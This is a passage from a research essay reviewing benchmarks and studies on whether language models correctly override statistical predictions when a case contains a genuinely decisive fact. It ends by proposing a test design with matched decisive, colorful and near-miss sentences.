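| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | .18 | .816 |
| Kimi K2.5 | .99 | .19 | .795 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | .94 | .23 | .714 |
| Qwen3-32B | .90 | .25 | .653 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | .87 | .24 | .637 |
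| GPT-5.4 | .92 | .31 | .610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .80 | .39 | .410 |
| Human raters | .96 | .10 | .867 |

Every model applied a removed constraint more often than it missed a real one, so accuracy on the Active versions alone overstates how well all ten perform. GPT-5.4 got 92 percent of the Active versions right but only 69 percent of the Removed versions, for an average of about 80 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the Active versions but came fourth in selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, its usual answer was the exceptional one whether or not the constraint applied.

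Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human raters, and the difference was smaller than sampling error. The raters' score is also somewhat inflated, because their own judgments determined which scenarios were kept. The best four models seem to have been about as selective as people on these questions, and the weakest much less so.

Most of the missed constraints were again of the presence type. Together, the ten models gave the exceptional answer 73 percent of the time when an object had to be at the destination, compared with 92 to nearly 100 percent for the other types. GPT-5.4 gave it only 47 percent of the time. When asked about getting new tires put on a car at a shop across the street, the models on average recommended driving less than half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on the 16 presence scenarios, and two other models were right 96 percent of the time,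 so Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models haven't solved the car-wash problem isn't true of all of them.

False alarms were spread much more evenly across the types of constraint. Many would also be harmless. Driving a short distance to buy a gift card wastes only a little fuel, whereas walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty.

A careless grading method can reintroduce the same confusion. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers whose correctness they already knew. When the grading instructions described the constraint from the Active version, GPT-5.4 marked 95 of 96 correct answers to Removed versions as wrong. When the instructions included only the question, the correct answer and the response, it made no mistakes in 480 gradings.

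### Prompts that seemed to fix the problem

Other researchers had reported that better instructions solve the car-wash question. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended walking all 20 times it was asked the question without instructions. When it had to answer under four headings taken from job-interview training (situation, task, action and result), it recommended driving, the correct answer, 17 times out of 20. When it was told that the user's car was parked in the driveway but not given the headings, it answered correctly only 6 times. With the headings, the user's details and some further background, it was right all 20 times.

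Jo's explanation is that the "task" heading makes the model write down its goal before it answers. In all 17 successes, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the 3 failures it had described it as getting the person there.

The method was much less reliable inside a longer prompt. In Jo's follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same short prompt. When Jo put the four headings inside the long prompt of a commercial interview-coaching program, the model was right 0 or 30 percent of the time, depending on the user profile. The long prompt also encouraged the model to lead with specifics. In one reply, the model recommended walking before it worked through the headings and correctly noted that the car had to be there.

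Neither experiment included an errand that could be done on foot, so it is unclear whether Jo's headings made the model track the purpose of the trip or made it recommend driving to everyone.

Li and colleagues tested four models on pairs with three similar prompts. The prompts asked the model to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably improved selectivity. Asking DeepSeek R1 to break down the goal raised its score by .04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions barely changed its accuracy on Active versions but increased its false alarms by 5 percentage points.

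A fourth prompt, which asked the model to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable, did far more damage. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on Active versions hardly changed, but its false alarms rose by 31 points and its selectivity fell from .84 to about .53. A test using only the Active versions would have shown almost no effect.

These results don't refute Jo, because Li and colleagues didn't test the four headings or try any of their prompts on Claude Sonnet 4.5. CORE-100's response format also puts the answer on the first line. If Li and colleagues kept that format when they added the prompts, it may have weakened instructions that work by making a model reason before it answers. The evidence on listing conditions is mixed, since on HOB the same prompt improved GPT-5.4's results both with and without the constraint.

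A one-sided test can also make a fix look more effective than it is. For *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that each assume something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, objected and declined in 54.8 percent of cases. Wu and colleagues also gave two models a short instruction to check feasibility before answering, and both scored higher. But they had selected questions that strong models got wrong and included no feasible ones, so a model that had learned to object to everything would also have seemed fixed.

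### Newer models and impossible beams

The models in CORE-100 are no longer the strongest. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) measured both errors on newer models in October. They wrote engineering problems about loaded steel beams and spinning disks. In some, the stated load or speed was 0.01 to 30 percent above the limit at which the beam would collapse or the disk would burst. The model had to calculate several quantities and report the problem as solved or unsolvable.

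Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs and none of the 70 possible ones, a selectivity of 1. The possible and impossible designs were separate random draws rather than minimal pairs, but the result shows that a model can avoid both errors when it can calculate whether a fact is decisive.

Other recent models made opposite errors. GPT-6-Luna rejected 29 of 38 impossible designs in the main set, but also 18 of 38 possible ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected no possible designs and only 1 of 20 impossible beams, although it calculated precise collapse loads when asked for them separately. In some replies, it stated that the load was too great and then reported the problem as solved. Claude Opus 5 made no errors when Yang and Wang asked only whether new designs were feasible.

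Claude Opus 5 could evidently recognize the decisive fact, but it often failed to act on it when it also had numbers to calculate. A model that has to read a long case file and write a full report might fail in the same way.

### The gray couch cover

CORE-100 provides little evidence about pseudo-exceptions. The irrelevant clauses in its SalienceControl versions changed accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points, but they were very bland, such as a mention of a light gray cover in a scenario about moving a couch. Jones's clinician, by contrast, had a detail that seemed to explain something. The researchers also added the clauses only to scenarios where the constraint applied, so a clause could distract a model from a real exception but could not cause a false one.

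Like the medical experiments, CORE-100 gave the models no statistical rule, so it can't show whether they would require stronger evidence to depart from a prediction of .99 than from one of .75.

Finally, exceptions were common, since the constraint applied in one case of each pair. The judge in the earlier worked example did worse than the rule despite a selectivity of .85, because only 1 percent of cases were exceptions.

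### Almond milk

*MuSeToM* (Chan, Chung and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that uses much more tempting details. A character holds a belief and then sees, tastes or otherwise senses something, and the model has to decide whether the belief should change. Noor, for example, thinks her cappuccino contains oat milk. She should change her mind if the foam tastes of almonds, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby, which could be for another drink.

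Chan and colleagues call the carton a hard negative, a cue that is relevant to the belief but too weak to overturn it. Easy negatives are cues unrelated to the belief. The 2,415 items include both kinds, along with cues that do justify changing the belief. Language models drafted the cues, and three human annotators removed implausible ones and assigned the labels.

The test covered eighteen models, none of them among the leading models of late 2026. MiniMax-M2.5 was the most accurate model on the basic yes-or-no question, at 86 percent, compared with 94 percent for three graduate students. But it was 46 percentage points better at accepting sufficient cues than at rejecting hard negatives, so it must have accepted at least 46 percent of the hard negatives. Its selectivity between the two was therefore at most .54. GPT-4o's gap was 69 points, so its selectivity was at most .31.

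In 138 groups of items, the story, the original belief and the type of sensation stayed the same while the cue varied. Models judged both a sufficient cue and its matching hard negative correctly only 26.7 percent of the time. Flipping a coin for each answer would get both right 25 percent of the time. With easy negatives, the models got both right 47.4 percent of the time.

Asking models to reason step by step barely helped. Across eight models, in a version with an extra distracting cue, the rejection of hard negatives rose by 2.4 points on average and the acceptance of sufficient cues fell by 2.1, so selectivity rose by only 0.3 points. Chan and colleagues add the two changes together as a "filtering gain" of 4.5 points, which counts the additional missed cues as an improvement.

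These hard negatives are the closest match in the paired experiments to Jones's mother problem. The match isn't perfect, because the correct label depends on how much evidence a change of mind requires. A carton of almond milk on the counter is a reason for some doubt about the oats, and the instructions allow Noor to become less confident without changing her belief. Some of the models' errors may reflect a lower threshold. Still, the human annotators mostly agreed on the threshold, and the models' answers were far from consistent with it.

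### Two sources and a sham

A model might accept a weak cue because it fails to identify the cue as weak, or because it identifies the weakness but still gives the cue too much influence. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, separated these possibilities in 500 scenarios. In one test, two sources disagree about a fact. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports, and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked 13 models which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim to accept. They then swapped the sources' records and asked again.

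The table covers six of the models. The last column shows how far the exchange moved each model's choices toward the source that now had the better record.

| Model | Identified the better source | Effect of exchanging the records (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
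| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, because the disagreement remains unresolved. But if the two claims were equally likely beforehand and the records are a fair guide, the odds favor the better source by (7/8 × 4/8) / (1/8 × 4/8), or 7 to 1. A model would then be right most often by always siding with that source, as GPT-6 Sol did. GPT-5.4 identified the better source, but its choices mostly didn't reflect this.

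The researchers then tried to increase the influence of the records in three of the Qwen models by adding text to each scenario. One addition was a sham of irrelevant material of matched length. The others restated the relevant facts in prose, organized them by source, or organized them and added a general principle for weighing evidence. The table shows the effect of exchanging the records, in percentage points.

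| Added text | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Sham | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Facts organized by source | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Facts organized, plus weighing principle | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Both models already had the facts, so most of the improvement came from repeating them and explaining how to use them. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed within 0.6 points of zero under all of these conditions.

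The sham was useful on a different measure, the effect of the order in which the reports appeared. Order should make no difference, but it changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by 41.8 points. Restating the facts reduced this effect to 6.6 points, but the sham alone reduced it to 16.0, so about three-quarters of the improvement came from adding text unrelated to the question.

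## Predicting real outcomes from case text

In nearly all of these experiments, whoever wrote or rated the case decided the right answer. Predictions about real people can instead be checked against what happened, such as whether a parolee was arrested again. The drawback is that nobody has marked which files contain a decisive fact.

### GPT-5 and the parole transcripts

*Computational Clinical Judgment* (Laqueur and Copus, 2026) came closest to testing Meehl's question on real cases. Seven language models read the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and assessed each person's risk of rearrest. The study compared their assessments with those of a statistical model trained on 4,000 cases, each described by 91 facts from administrative records. GPT-5 made better predictions than the statistical model without being trained on arrest outcomes for the task. However, the reasons GPT-5 gave did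 not reliably explain its predictions.

The statistical model was probably a strong baseline. Its description matches a model that Laqueur and Copus fitted to data on 4,168 men released on parole in New York (*An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, 2022). That model uses 91 variables, including age, sentence, time in prison and arrest history. On men left out of the fitting, it had an AUC of .79 for any arrest within three years and .72 for a violent felony arrest. The company behind COMPAS, a widely used commercial risk tool, describes an AUC of .76 or higher as excellent.

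GPT-5's result may come from weighing common facts rather than from spotting broken legs. Laqueur and Copus do list the inability to use rare details of a case among the weaknesses of statistical methods. But most parole hearings cover what someone did in prison and where they will live and work afterwards, and each of these facts might change the odds a little. A model that weighed them sensibly could predict better than the 91 variables even if no case contained a decisive fact.

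The sample of 113 cases may have included hardly any genuine exceptions. If 1 percent of cases are genuine exceptions, a sample that size contains about one on average, and about a third of such samples contain none.

The sample is also small for measuring average accuracy. If a third of the 113 people had a new arrest, an AUC of .79 would have a 95 percent margin of error of nearly .10 either way. Comparing two predictors on the same people is usually more precise than that, but testing seven models makes it more likely that one will come out ahead by chance. Correcting the rule on a single exception would raise the AUC by less than .03, so a real ability to spot exceptions would be indistinguishable from chance variation.

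Parole boards may also have removed some of the exceptions. From 2012 to 2015, the New York board released only about a fifth of the people it heard. If a man threatened a witness during his hearing, the board presumably kept him in prison, so his transcript would be missing from any sample of people it chose to release. But the 2022 study suggests that the board wasn't screening out much hidden danger. For men whom the board refused and who left prison when their sentences ended, the statistical model predicted arrests accurately overall and only slightly underestimated violent arrests.

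### Who is right when they disagree

A more informative analysis would look only at the cases where GPT-5 and the statistical model disagree. Suppose both sets of predictions are converted to yes or no, the two disagree about 20 of the 113 people, and GPT-5 is right about 13 of those 20. GPT-5 would then be right about six more people than the statistical model, a gain of 5 percentage points. Tossing a coin for each disagreement would do at least this well about 13 percent of the time.

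The next step is to read those 20 transcripts and ask what could have justified each departure. If one of the 13 successes involved a man newly paralyzed by a stroke and the other 12 involved steady work and a place to live, GPT-5 would mostly be better at weighing ordinary information. The seven failures should be read too, because they would contain the colorful details that misled it. The readers should not know who had a new arrest, since almost any detail can look decisive once the outcome is known.

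GPT-5's explanations can't establish what it relied on, given what Laqueur and Copus found about them. Deleting the passage in question and checking whether the prediction changes would be a better test.

Some disagreement would arise even without the transcripts, because there are often many equally accurate models that give the same person different predictions (*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, 2026). A second statistical model using the same 91 variables might also disagree with the first on a dozen people. It would be worth counting those disagreements before treating each of GPT-5's departures from the first model as a response to the text.

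### A test for added information

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test of whether a judge knows anything relevant that the rule's variables leave out. Comparing the judge's accuracy with the rule's doesn't answer this, because a doctor may notice something important that a formula lacks and still predict worse by weighing everything else carelessly.

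Their test relies on pairs of cases that look the same to the rule. If a doctor who had only the rule's variables admits one of two identical patients to the hospital and sends the other home, the difference must be whim. The admitted patient should then be no likelier than the other to turn out to need admission. The procedure is as follows:

1. Find pairs of cases with identical, or nearly identical, values on all the rule's variables.
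2. Count the judge's errors in these cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the judge's two predictions, so that each case gets the prediction made for the other.
4. Count the errors again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, say 1,000.
6. See how often the shuffled predictions do as well as the real ones. If they almost never do, the judge was using information that the variables don't contain.

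Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The rule was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as blood pressure, pulse and hemoglobin. The physicians admitted 86 percent of the patients and were right 55 percent of the time, counting an admission as right if the patient later needed urgent treatment, died or was readmitted. Admitting only the patients who scored above 1 would have been right 60 percent of the time. The rule would have admitted 98 percent of the patients with bad outcomes, while the physicians admitted 99 percent of them.

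But the physicians passed the test easily. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, the physicians admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two had a bad outcome. In 42 of those 44 pairs, they had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome. By talking to patients, they could have learned things that are not in the score, such as whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

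That 42 to 2 result probably makes the physicians look somewhat better than they were. Urgent treatment in the hospital counted as a bad outcome, and patients who were sent home could receive it only if they came back. Alur and colleagues point out that a different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and that they counted readmissions, which reduces the problem. They also acknowledge that their method doesn't account for predictions that affect the outcome, which is also a problem with the parole records.

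Passing the test doesn't mean a judge should be free to override the rule. In the earlier worked example, the judge's overrides lowered accuracy, but the rule was wrong in 37 percent of the cases the judge overrode and in only 25 percent of the rest. The overrides therefore contain information about when the rule is wrong, and with enough cases the judge would pass.

One could run the test on GPT-5's parole predictions. No two people are likely to match on all 91 variables, but Alur and colleagues note that one can match on the rule's own prediction instead, pairing people with about the same predicted risk. The 113 people would make 56 pairs. If a third of the people had a new arrest, at most about 25 pairs would include one person who had one and one who didn't. GPT-5 would have to give the higher risk to the person with the new arrest in at least 18 of those 25 pairs for chance to be an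 unlikely explanation.

Even then, the information might be the ordinary kind. One could remove every pair in which a transcript contains a plausibly decisive fact and rerun the test. If GPT-5 still passed, it must have been using information in the remaining pairs.

### What models get from notes

Several other studies offer hints about which kind of information models take from text, and most suggest it is the ordinary kind. The most direct evidence comes from *ClinStructor* (2025), which predicted hospital deaths from admission notes. A large language model reduced each patient's notes to answers to 50 questions. Researchers then trained smaller models to predict death from either the answers or the full notes. With the better of two versions of the questions, the top score was .869 from the answers and .882 from the full notes. With the other version, it was .860 and .889.

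A list of 50 questions leaves out a mishap that occurs once in 5,000 patients. If these models had depended heavily on such facts, their predictions should have been much less accurate with the lists than with the notes. Broken legs could account for some of the small gap in accuracy, but so does everything else the 50 answers leave out. A model trained on past deaths may also have missed a decisive fact in the notes, so the gap reflects only the information in the notes that the models used.

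Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism and Peer Influence with LLM Text Embeddings*, studied low-security correctional facilities where residents write one another messages of praise and correction. They used a language model to turn between 80,000 and 120,000 of these messages into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Predictions of recidivism were 30 percent more accurate with the embeddings than with only the facts known before each person entered. Rare facts seem unlikely to produce a gain that large. A predictor fitted to embeddings learns from patterns that recur across many residents, so the gain seems to come from many small adjustments.

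Language models that receive no training on the outcomes perform differently. In *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (2026), they estimated cancer patients' survival times from written descriptions about as accurately as specialized statistical models, but were worse at telling which patients were at higher risk. A statistical model fitted to the particular cancer still beat them on most measures. This suggests that they could estimate the typical prognosis well, which is roughly what a table provides, but were less good at judging how individual patients differed from it.

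Case text doesn't always give language models an advantage, and many hospital predictions rely mainly on structured records. In *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, Brown, Yan and colleagues found that models trained on a hospital's own records did better than language models.

The best evidence about missed exceptions comes from law. *Predicting the Court* tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every case argued before the US Supreme Court in the term that began in October 2025. The models were surprisingly accurate about some aspects of the decisions, but much of their success in predicting individual justices reflected the usual ideological alignments, which a simple table could also capture. They predicted too many ideologically divided decisions, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court resolved on narrow, often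 technical grounds.

A technical defect that lets the justices avoid the political question is a fairly good legal equivalent of a broken leg, because it is specific to the case and makes the usual pattern irrelevant. These models apparently followed the pattern too often, although a narrow ground for a decision is much easier to recognize after the Court has chosen it.

### Models that adjust a forecast

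In all of these studies the model made its own prediction. A few researchers have instead let a model adjust a statistical forecast, which is much closer to what Meehl's clinicians did. Most of this work concerns sales, electricity and similar quantities that change over time.

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at the travel company Trip.com. A statistical model forecasts daily ticket sales, and a language model can look up holidays and past sales and then revise the forecast for particular dates. In one trial on a Chinese domestic air route, the forecast covered 23 days in February 2026, the last nine of which were the Spring Festival holiday. The statistical forecast was off by an average of 530 a day, and the revised forecast by 119.

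This gain came from two large, justified overrides, one for the days leading up to the holiday and one for the holiday itself. The language model based both on the same point in the lunar calendar in earlier years. The nine holiday days account for about 72 percent of the total reduction in error.

This exception was easy to find, however, because Spring Festival comes every year and the statistical model had not been given its dates. Prophet, an older forecasting program that did have the dates, missed by 342 a day, so an accurate forecast required more than that. The trial also covered only one route, over a period chosen because it included the holiday, so it doesn't show how often the system would revise the forecast for an ordinary week without good reason.

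*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on seven datasets, using numerical information such as weather and promotions instead of free text. The system separates two steps that a human forecaster might combine. GPT-5 mini first rates the effect of each factor on a five-point scale, with a middle option for no meaningful effect, and then decides how much to change the forecast. Once the true figure is known, the system works out which ratings would have led to the best change, and stores them for later use if that change would have improved the forecast. It never stores cases in which the forecast was best left alone, and this omission could encourage needless changes.

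The results allow a rough check on whether the gains came from a few large corrections, because squaring the errors gives big misses much more weight. If every error shrank by 10 percent, the average squared error would fall by 19 percent. A larger fall would mean the improvement was concentrated in the biggest misses. The table compares the adjusted forecasts with the original ones.

| Dataset | Fall in average error | Fall in squared error if all errors shrank equally | Actual fall in squared error |
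|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices, Nordic market | 4% | 8% | 22% |
| Electricity prices, PJM (US) | 14% | 26% | 29% |
| Electricity prices, Belgium | 3% | 6% | 6% |
| Electricity prices, France | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| Electricity prices, Germany | 15% | 27% | 29% |
| Electricity demand, Europe | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Retail sales, Rossmann stores | 9% | 17% | 29% |

In most of the datasets, errors of all sizes seem to have shrunk by similar proportions, which suggests many modest improvements. But for the Nordic prices and the Rossmann sales, the system mainly reduced large errors, perhaps because a store promotion can greatly change a day's sales.

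*Beyond Naïve Prompting* (Ashok, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 71 tasks that combine real data with a written note about something that affects the forecast. The models were told to correct a statistical forecast only where the note was relevant. Chronos, a statistical model, had an error score of .492 (lower is better). Claude Sonnet 4.5's corrections reduced this to .110 and GPT-5.2's to .167, using the better of two correction methods for each. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, made the forecast worse with both methods.

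In a separate experiment without the statistical forecast, the models had to explain how the note should affect their prediction before they made one. Ashok and colleagues counted a task as a success when the explanation was right and the note reduced the error in the affected part of the forecast by at least half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 succeeded on 75 percent of tasks. Models of every size sometimes gave the right explanation but failed to act on it, much as GPT-5 often mentioned the planted fact in MedEinst but kept its old diagnosis.

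The gains in these tasks came from large, justified changes, which was almost inevitable because every note contained something the forecaster needed to know. A model that reacted strongly to any note would have done well, so the tasks can't measure false overrides.

A medical example gives less reason for confidence. In *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, a statistical model favored one of two kinds of breathing support, or neither, and a language model then made the final recommendation based on treatment guidelines and the patient's data. Three critical care physicians reviewed 20 cases. The language model's recommendations followed the guidelines in 95 percent of the cases, but the physicians agreed with its recommendations in only 65 percent. In six cases, they thought it had left out clinically important information.

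According to the preprint version, the researchers picked the 20 cases partly to include disagreements between the two models, so 65 percent is not an estimate for ordinary patients. It also measures agreement with physicians, and 20 patients are far too few to show whose recommendations led to better outcomes.

Giving a model the rule's answer may also make it less likely to depart from that answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult published cases, with and without a clinician's opinion, and told the models to do their own analysis. When the clinician's list of possible diagnoses omitted the correct one, the models were on average 5.4 percentage points less likely to include it, and GPT-4o was 29.8 points less likely. Gemini 3 Pro was barely affected.

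A model might defer to a statistical forecast, such as a probability of .90, more or less than it would to a clinician's opinion. If it does defer to the forecast, some of its agreement with the rule will be copying, and an analysis of disagreements will miss exceptions that the model would have caught on its own. Researchers could check by asking for a prediction from the text alone, then asking again in a new conversation that includes the rule's figure.

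## How to build a test

In their 1989 review, Dawes, Faust and Meehl suggested an experiment in which a judge sees the data and the rule's conclusion and may depart from that conclusion. A language model can easily take the judge's place, but it is harder to assemble cases in which someone knows whether departing was right.

Meehl's contest between clinician and formula is a good starting point. As Recht describes it, Meehl kept to questions with a short list of possible outcomes and assumed that the clinician and the formula had the same information, which could include interviews and life histories. A yes-or-no outcome makes an override easy to recognize, so the test should keep it. But the model needs more information than the rule, because a judge who sees only the rule's inputs will never find a decisive fact that the rule missed. The rule should use a handful of coded facts, and the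 model should get those facts plus a text.

### The nearest existing test

No published test seems to combine a stated statistical rule, rare decisive facts and tempting pseudo-exceptions, but a new test could borrow many of its parts from existing work.

*Dr-CiK* (Tang, Williams and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test. It contains 279 forecasting tasks in fields such as transportation and healthcare. An AI agent has to search a pool of about 10,000 documents, roughly two-thirds of them distractors, for facts that bear on the forecast. Some distractors attach the right event to the wrong subject, like a report that Professor X's brother broke his leg. Others put the event at the wrong time, like a report of a cast that Professor X had removed long ago.

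Four of the five agents found less than 5 percent of the relevant evidence, and the fifth, OpenAI's Codex, found 28 percent. A small Gemini model had a forecasting error of .341 without any context and .253 with the relevant context. With what the four weaker agents had gathered, which was mostly distractors, its error rose to between .566 and .649. Compared with no context, this material raised the error by at least twice as much as the relevant context lowered it.

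Every task in Dr-CiK contains information the forecaster needs, so an agent never faces an ordinary case, where it should leave the forecast alone. The tasks also concern quantities rather than people's choices, and the forecaster starts from a series of past values rather than a rule's answer.

### Five versions of one evening

Each item in the proposed test would be a short file on one person, with a rule's prediction and two sentences that vary. Suppose the rule gives Professor X a .90 chance of going to the movies on Friday. One of the varying sentences comes from his doctor's office and has three forms:

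- **Neutral:** His doctor's office writes that he came in on Tuesday for his annual checkup and left with a reminder to book next year's.
- **Decisive:** His doctor's office writes that he broke his thigh bone on Tuesday and is at home in a cast from chest to ankle.
- **Canceled:** His doctor's office writes that he broke his thigh bone in 2019 and spent that spring in a cast from chest to ankle.

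The other sentence comes from a colleague and has two forms:

- **Neutral:** A colleague writes that he spoke at Monday's lunch about campus parking, and said that permits now cost him more than they did.
- **Colorful:** A colleague writes that he spoke at Monday's lunch about growing old, and said that films no longer move him as they did.

These combine into five kinds of case. The probabilities are based on an invented likelihood ratio of 1/200 for the cast, as before, and a ratio of .75 for the remark about films, on the assumption that it is as weak as Jones's mother problem.

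| Kind of case | Doctor's office | Colleague | Chance that he goes | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Neutral | Neutral | .90 | Keep to the rule |
| Genuine exception | Decisive | Neutral | .04 | Override |
| Pseudo-exception | Neutral | Colorful | .87 | Keep to the rule |
| Both details | Decisive | Colorful | .03 | Override |
| Near miss | Canceled | Neutral | .90 | Keep to the rule |

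The near miss uses almost the same words as the genuine exception, so a model that reacts to any mention of a cast will get it wrong. The version with both details is harder to interpret alone, because the professor's gloomy remark could lead a model to predict that he will stay home. Comparing that version with the pseudo-exception solves this, since the two differ only in the doctor's sentence.

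Near misses are difficult to write. An obvious one is that the cast came off last week, but someone who has just spent weeks in a cast from chest to ankle may barely be able to walk, so .90 would be much too high. A brother's broken leg is better, but the professor might spend Friday evening at his bedside, so the test should probably specify that the brother lives abroad.

The model should give both a yes-or-no prediction and a probability. A drop from .90 to .87 is a good response to the remark about films, but a yes-or-no answer alone would not show it. A probability also shows when a model moves in the wrong direction. Kwon and colleagues found this failure when their system adjusted electricity price forecasts. They also found that some adjustments moved a statistical forecast away from the truth when it was already close.

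Liao and colleagues offer a useful way to record departures from a forecast. Their system lets the language model edit only a copy of the original forecast and logs each change with the supporting evidence. A model in the proposed test could likewise identify the sentence it relied on for any override. The tester could then delete that sentence and ask again in a new conversation.

Some items should also vary the rule's probability while keeping the text the same. Suppose the file gives frequencies that imply a likelihood ratio of 1/40 for some fact. That fact would lower a prediction of .75 to .07 and one of .90 to .18, but one of .99 only to .71. A model that overrides all three predictions is ignoring how strong the rule's prediction is.

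### Who decides what is decisive

People can label the exceptions, even though they override rules too often, because hardly anyone misjudges a broken leg. Five raters could independently check each proposed decisive fact for Meehl's four marks: objectivity, agreement about its effect, no interaction, and no need for a doubtful theory.

Each rater would also estimate how many of 100 people like Professor X would still go to the movies if the fact were true of them. A fact would count as decisive only if at least four of the five raters found all four marks and estimated 20 or fewer. CORE-100 used a similar four-out-of-five standard. Ashok and colleagues also had five people per task check a written statement of how a note should affect the forecast. The raters should have different backgrounds, since five psychoanalysts, for example, might well agree that a mother problem is decisive.

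Their opinions are much less reliable for pseudo-exceptions, because people tend to mistake weak details for decisive ones. But many colorful details are common enough to count. The sociologist's 750 cases contained no broken legs, so they can't be used to measure the effect of one, but they can show that a common detail is weak. Suppose that 675 of those people went to the movies and 75 stayed home, and that 30 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second had complained that films no longer moved them. The likelihood ratio would be .75, with a 95 percent margin of error from about .56 to 1.01. That whole range is far above the 1/9 needed to reverse a prediction of .90.

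Labels for decisive facts would then come from raters, and labels for pseudo-exceptions from outcome records where these exist. A colorful detail that is too rare to tally could be included only if the raters agree that it is weak, and results for such details should be reported separately.

Facts that leave the probability between, say, .2 and .6 aren't clearly genuine exceptions or pseudo-exceptions. The test should exclude them, along with any fact on which the raters disagree. But a clinician can't exclude a patient whose file is ambiguous, and models would probably do worse on the excluded cases. The testers could still give models the disputed items and publish the answers without marking them right or wrong.

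### Matching the sentences

If the test cases are carelessly written, a model can pass without understanding them. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examines a test in which the model chooses which of two assumptions connects a reason to a claim. BERT, an early language model, scored as high as 77 percent, only three points below the average for untrained people. But when Niven and Kao trained it on the assumptions alone, it still reached 71 percent. One clue was the word "not." When only one assumption contained it, that assumption was right 61 percent of the time.

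The five sentences about Professor X avoid the most obvious clues to the answer, since each has 23 words and all versions of a sentence have the same source and position. The order of the two sentences and the order of the answer options should vary across items. The same writers should produce every kind of sentence, because otherwise their habits would distinguish the decisive facts from the rest. Chan and colleagues used several language models to draft the cues in MuSeToM so that no single model's style would dominate.

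Vividness should be checked separately, by a second group of raters who see each sentence without the rest of the file and score how striking it is from 1 to 7. The writers could then revise until the decisive and colorful sentences have similar average scores. Some decisive facts should be dull. For example, if a rule predicts that an American will fly to Japan tomorrow, the file might mention in passing that her passport expired on Tuesday.

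To look for remaining clues, a researcher can train a simple classifier on the inserted sentences alone and test whether it can identify the decisive ones in items it hasn't seen. If it is right much more than half the time on a balanced set, the wording contains clues to the answer. MuSeToM didn't entirely pass this kind of check.

A classifier can score high even on well-written items, because a sentence about a broken thigh bone really is more likely to be decisive than one about parking permits, and the classifier can learn that from the words. Niven and Kao addressed a similar problem by adding a reversed copy of each argument, so that an assumption that was right in one copy was wrong in the other. BERT's best score fell to 53 percent, where guessing would give 50.

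A broken-leg test could do the same by using each fact with two different predictions:

| Fact in the file | Rule predicts that he will go to the movies | Rule predicts that he will watch the late film on television at home |
|---|---|---|
| He is at home in a cast from chest to ankle | Decisive | Not decisive |
| The power is out on his street until morning | Not decisive | Decisive |

With these reversed items, the inserted sentence alone doesn't indicate whether to override, so a model that treats every dramatic fact as an exception will be wrong half the time. But they can't replace the colorful items. People have no theory of why a power cut at home would keep someone away from the movies, so it is a much less tempting reason to override than the professor's remark about films.

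### What to tell the model

The same files should go to each model under several conditions. All of them include the coded facts that the rule uses.

| Condition | What else the model gets |
|---|---|
| Rule only | The rule's probability |
| Text only | The text |
| Rule and text | The rule's probability and the text |
| Track record | The rule's probability, the text and the rule's past results |
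| Warning | The rule's probability, the text and a statement that exceptions are rare |

The rule-only condition is a control in which the model sees only the coded facts and the rule's prediction. If the model answers .70 when the rule predicts .90, its departures from the rule in other conditions may have little to do with the text.

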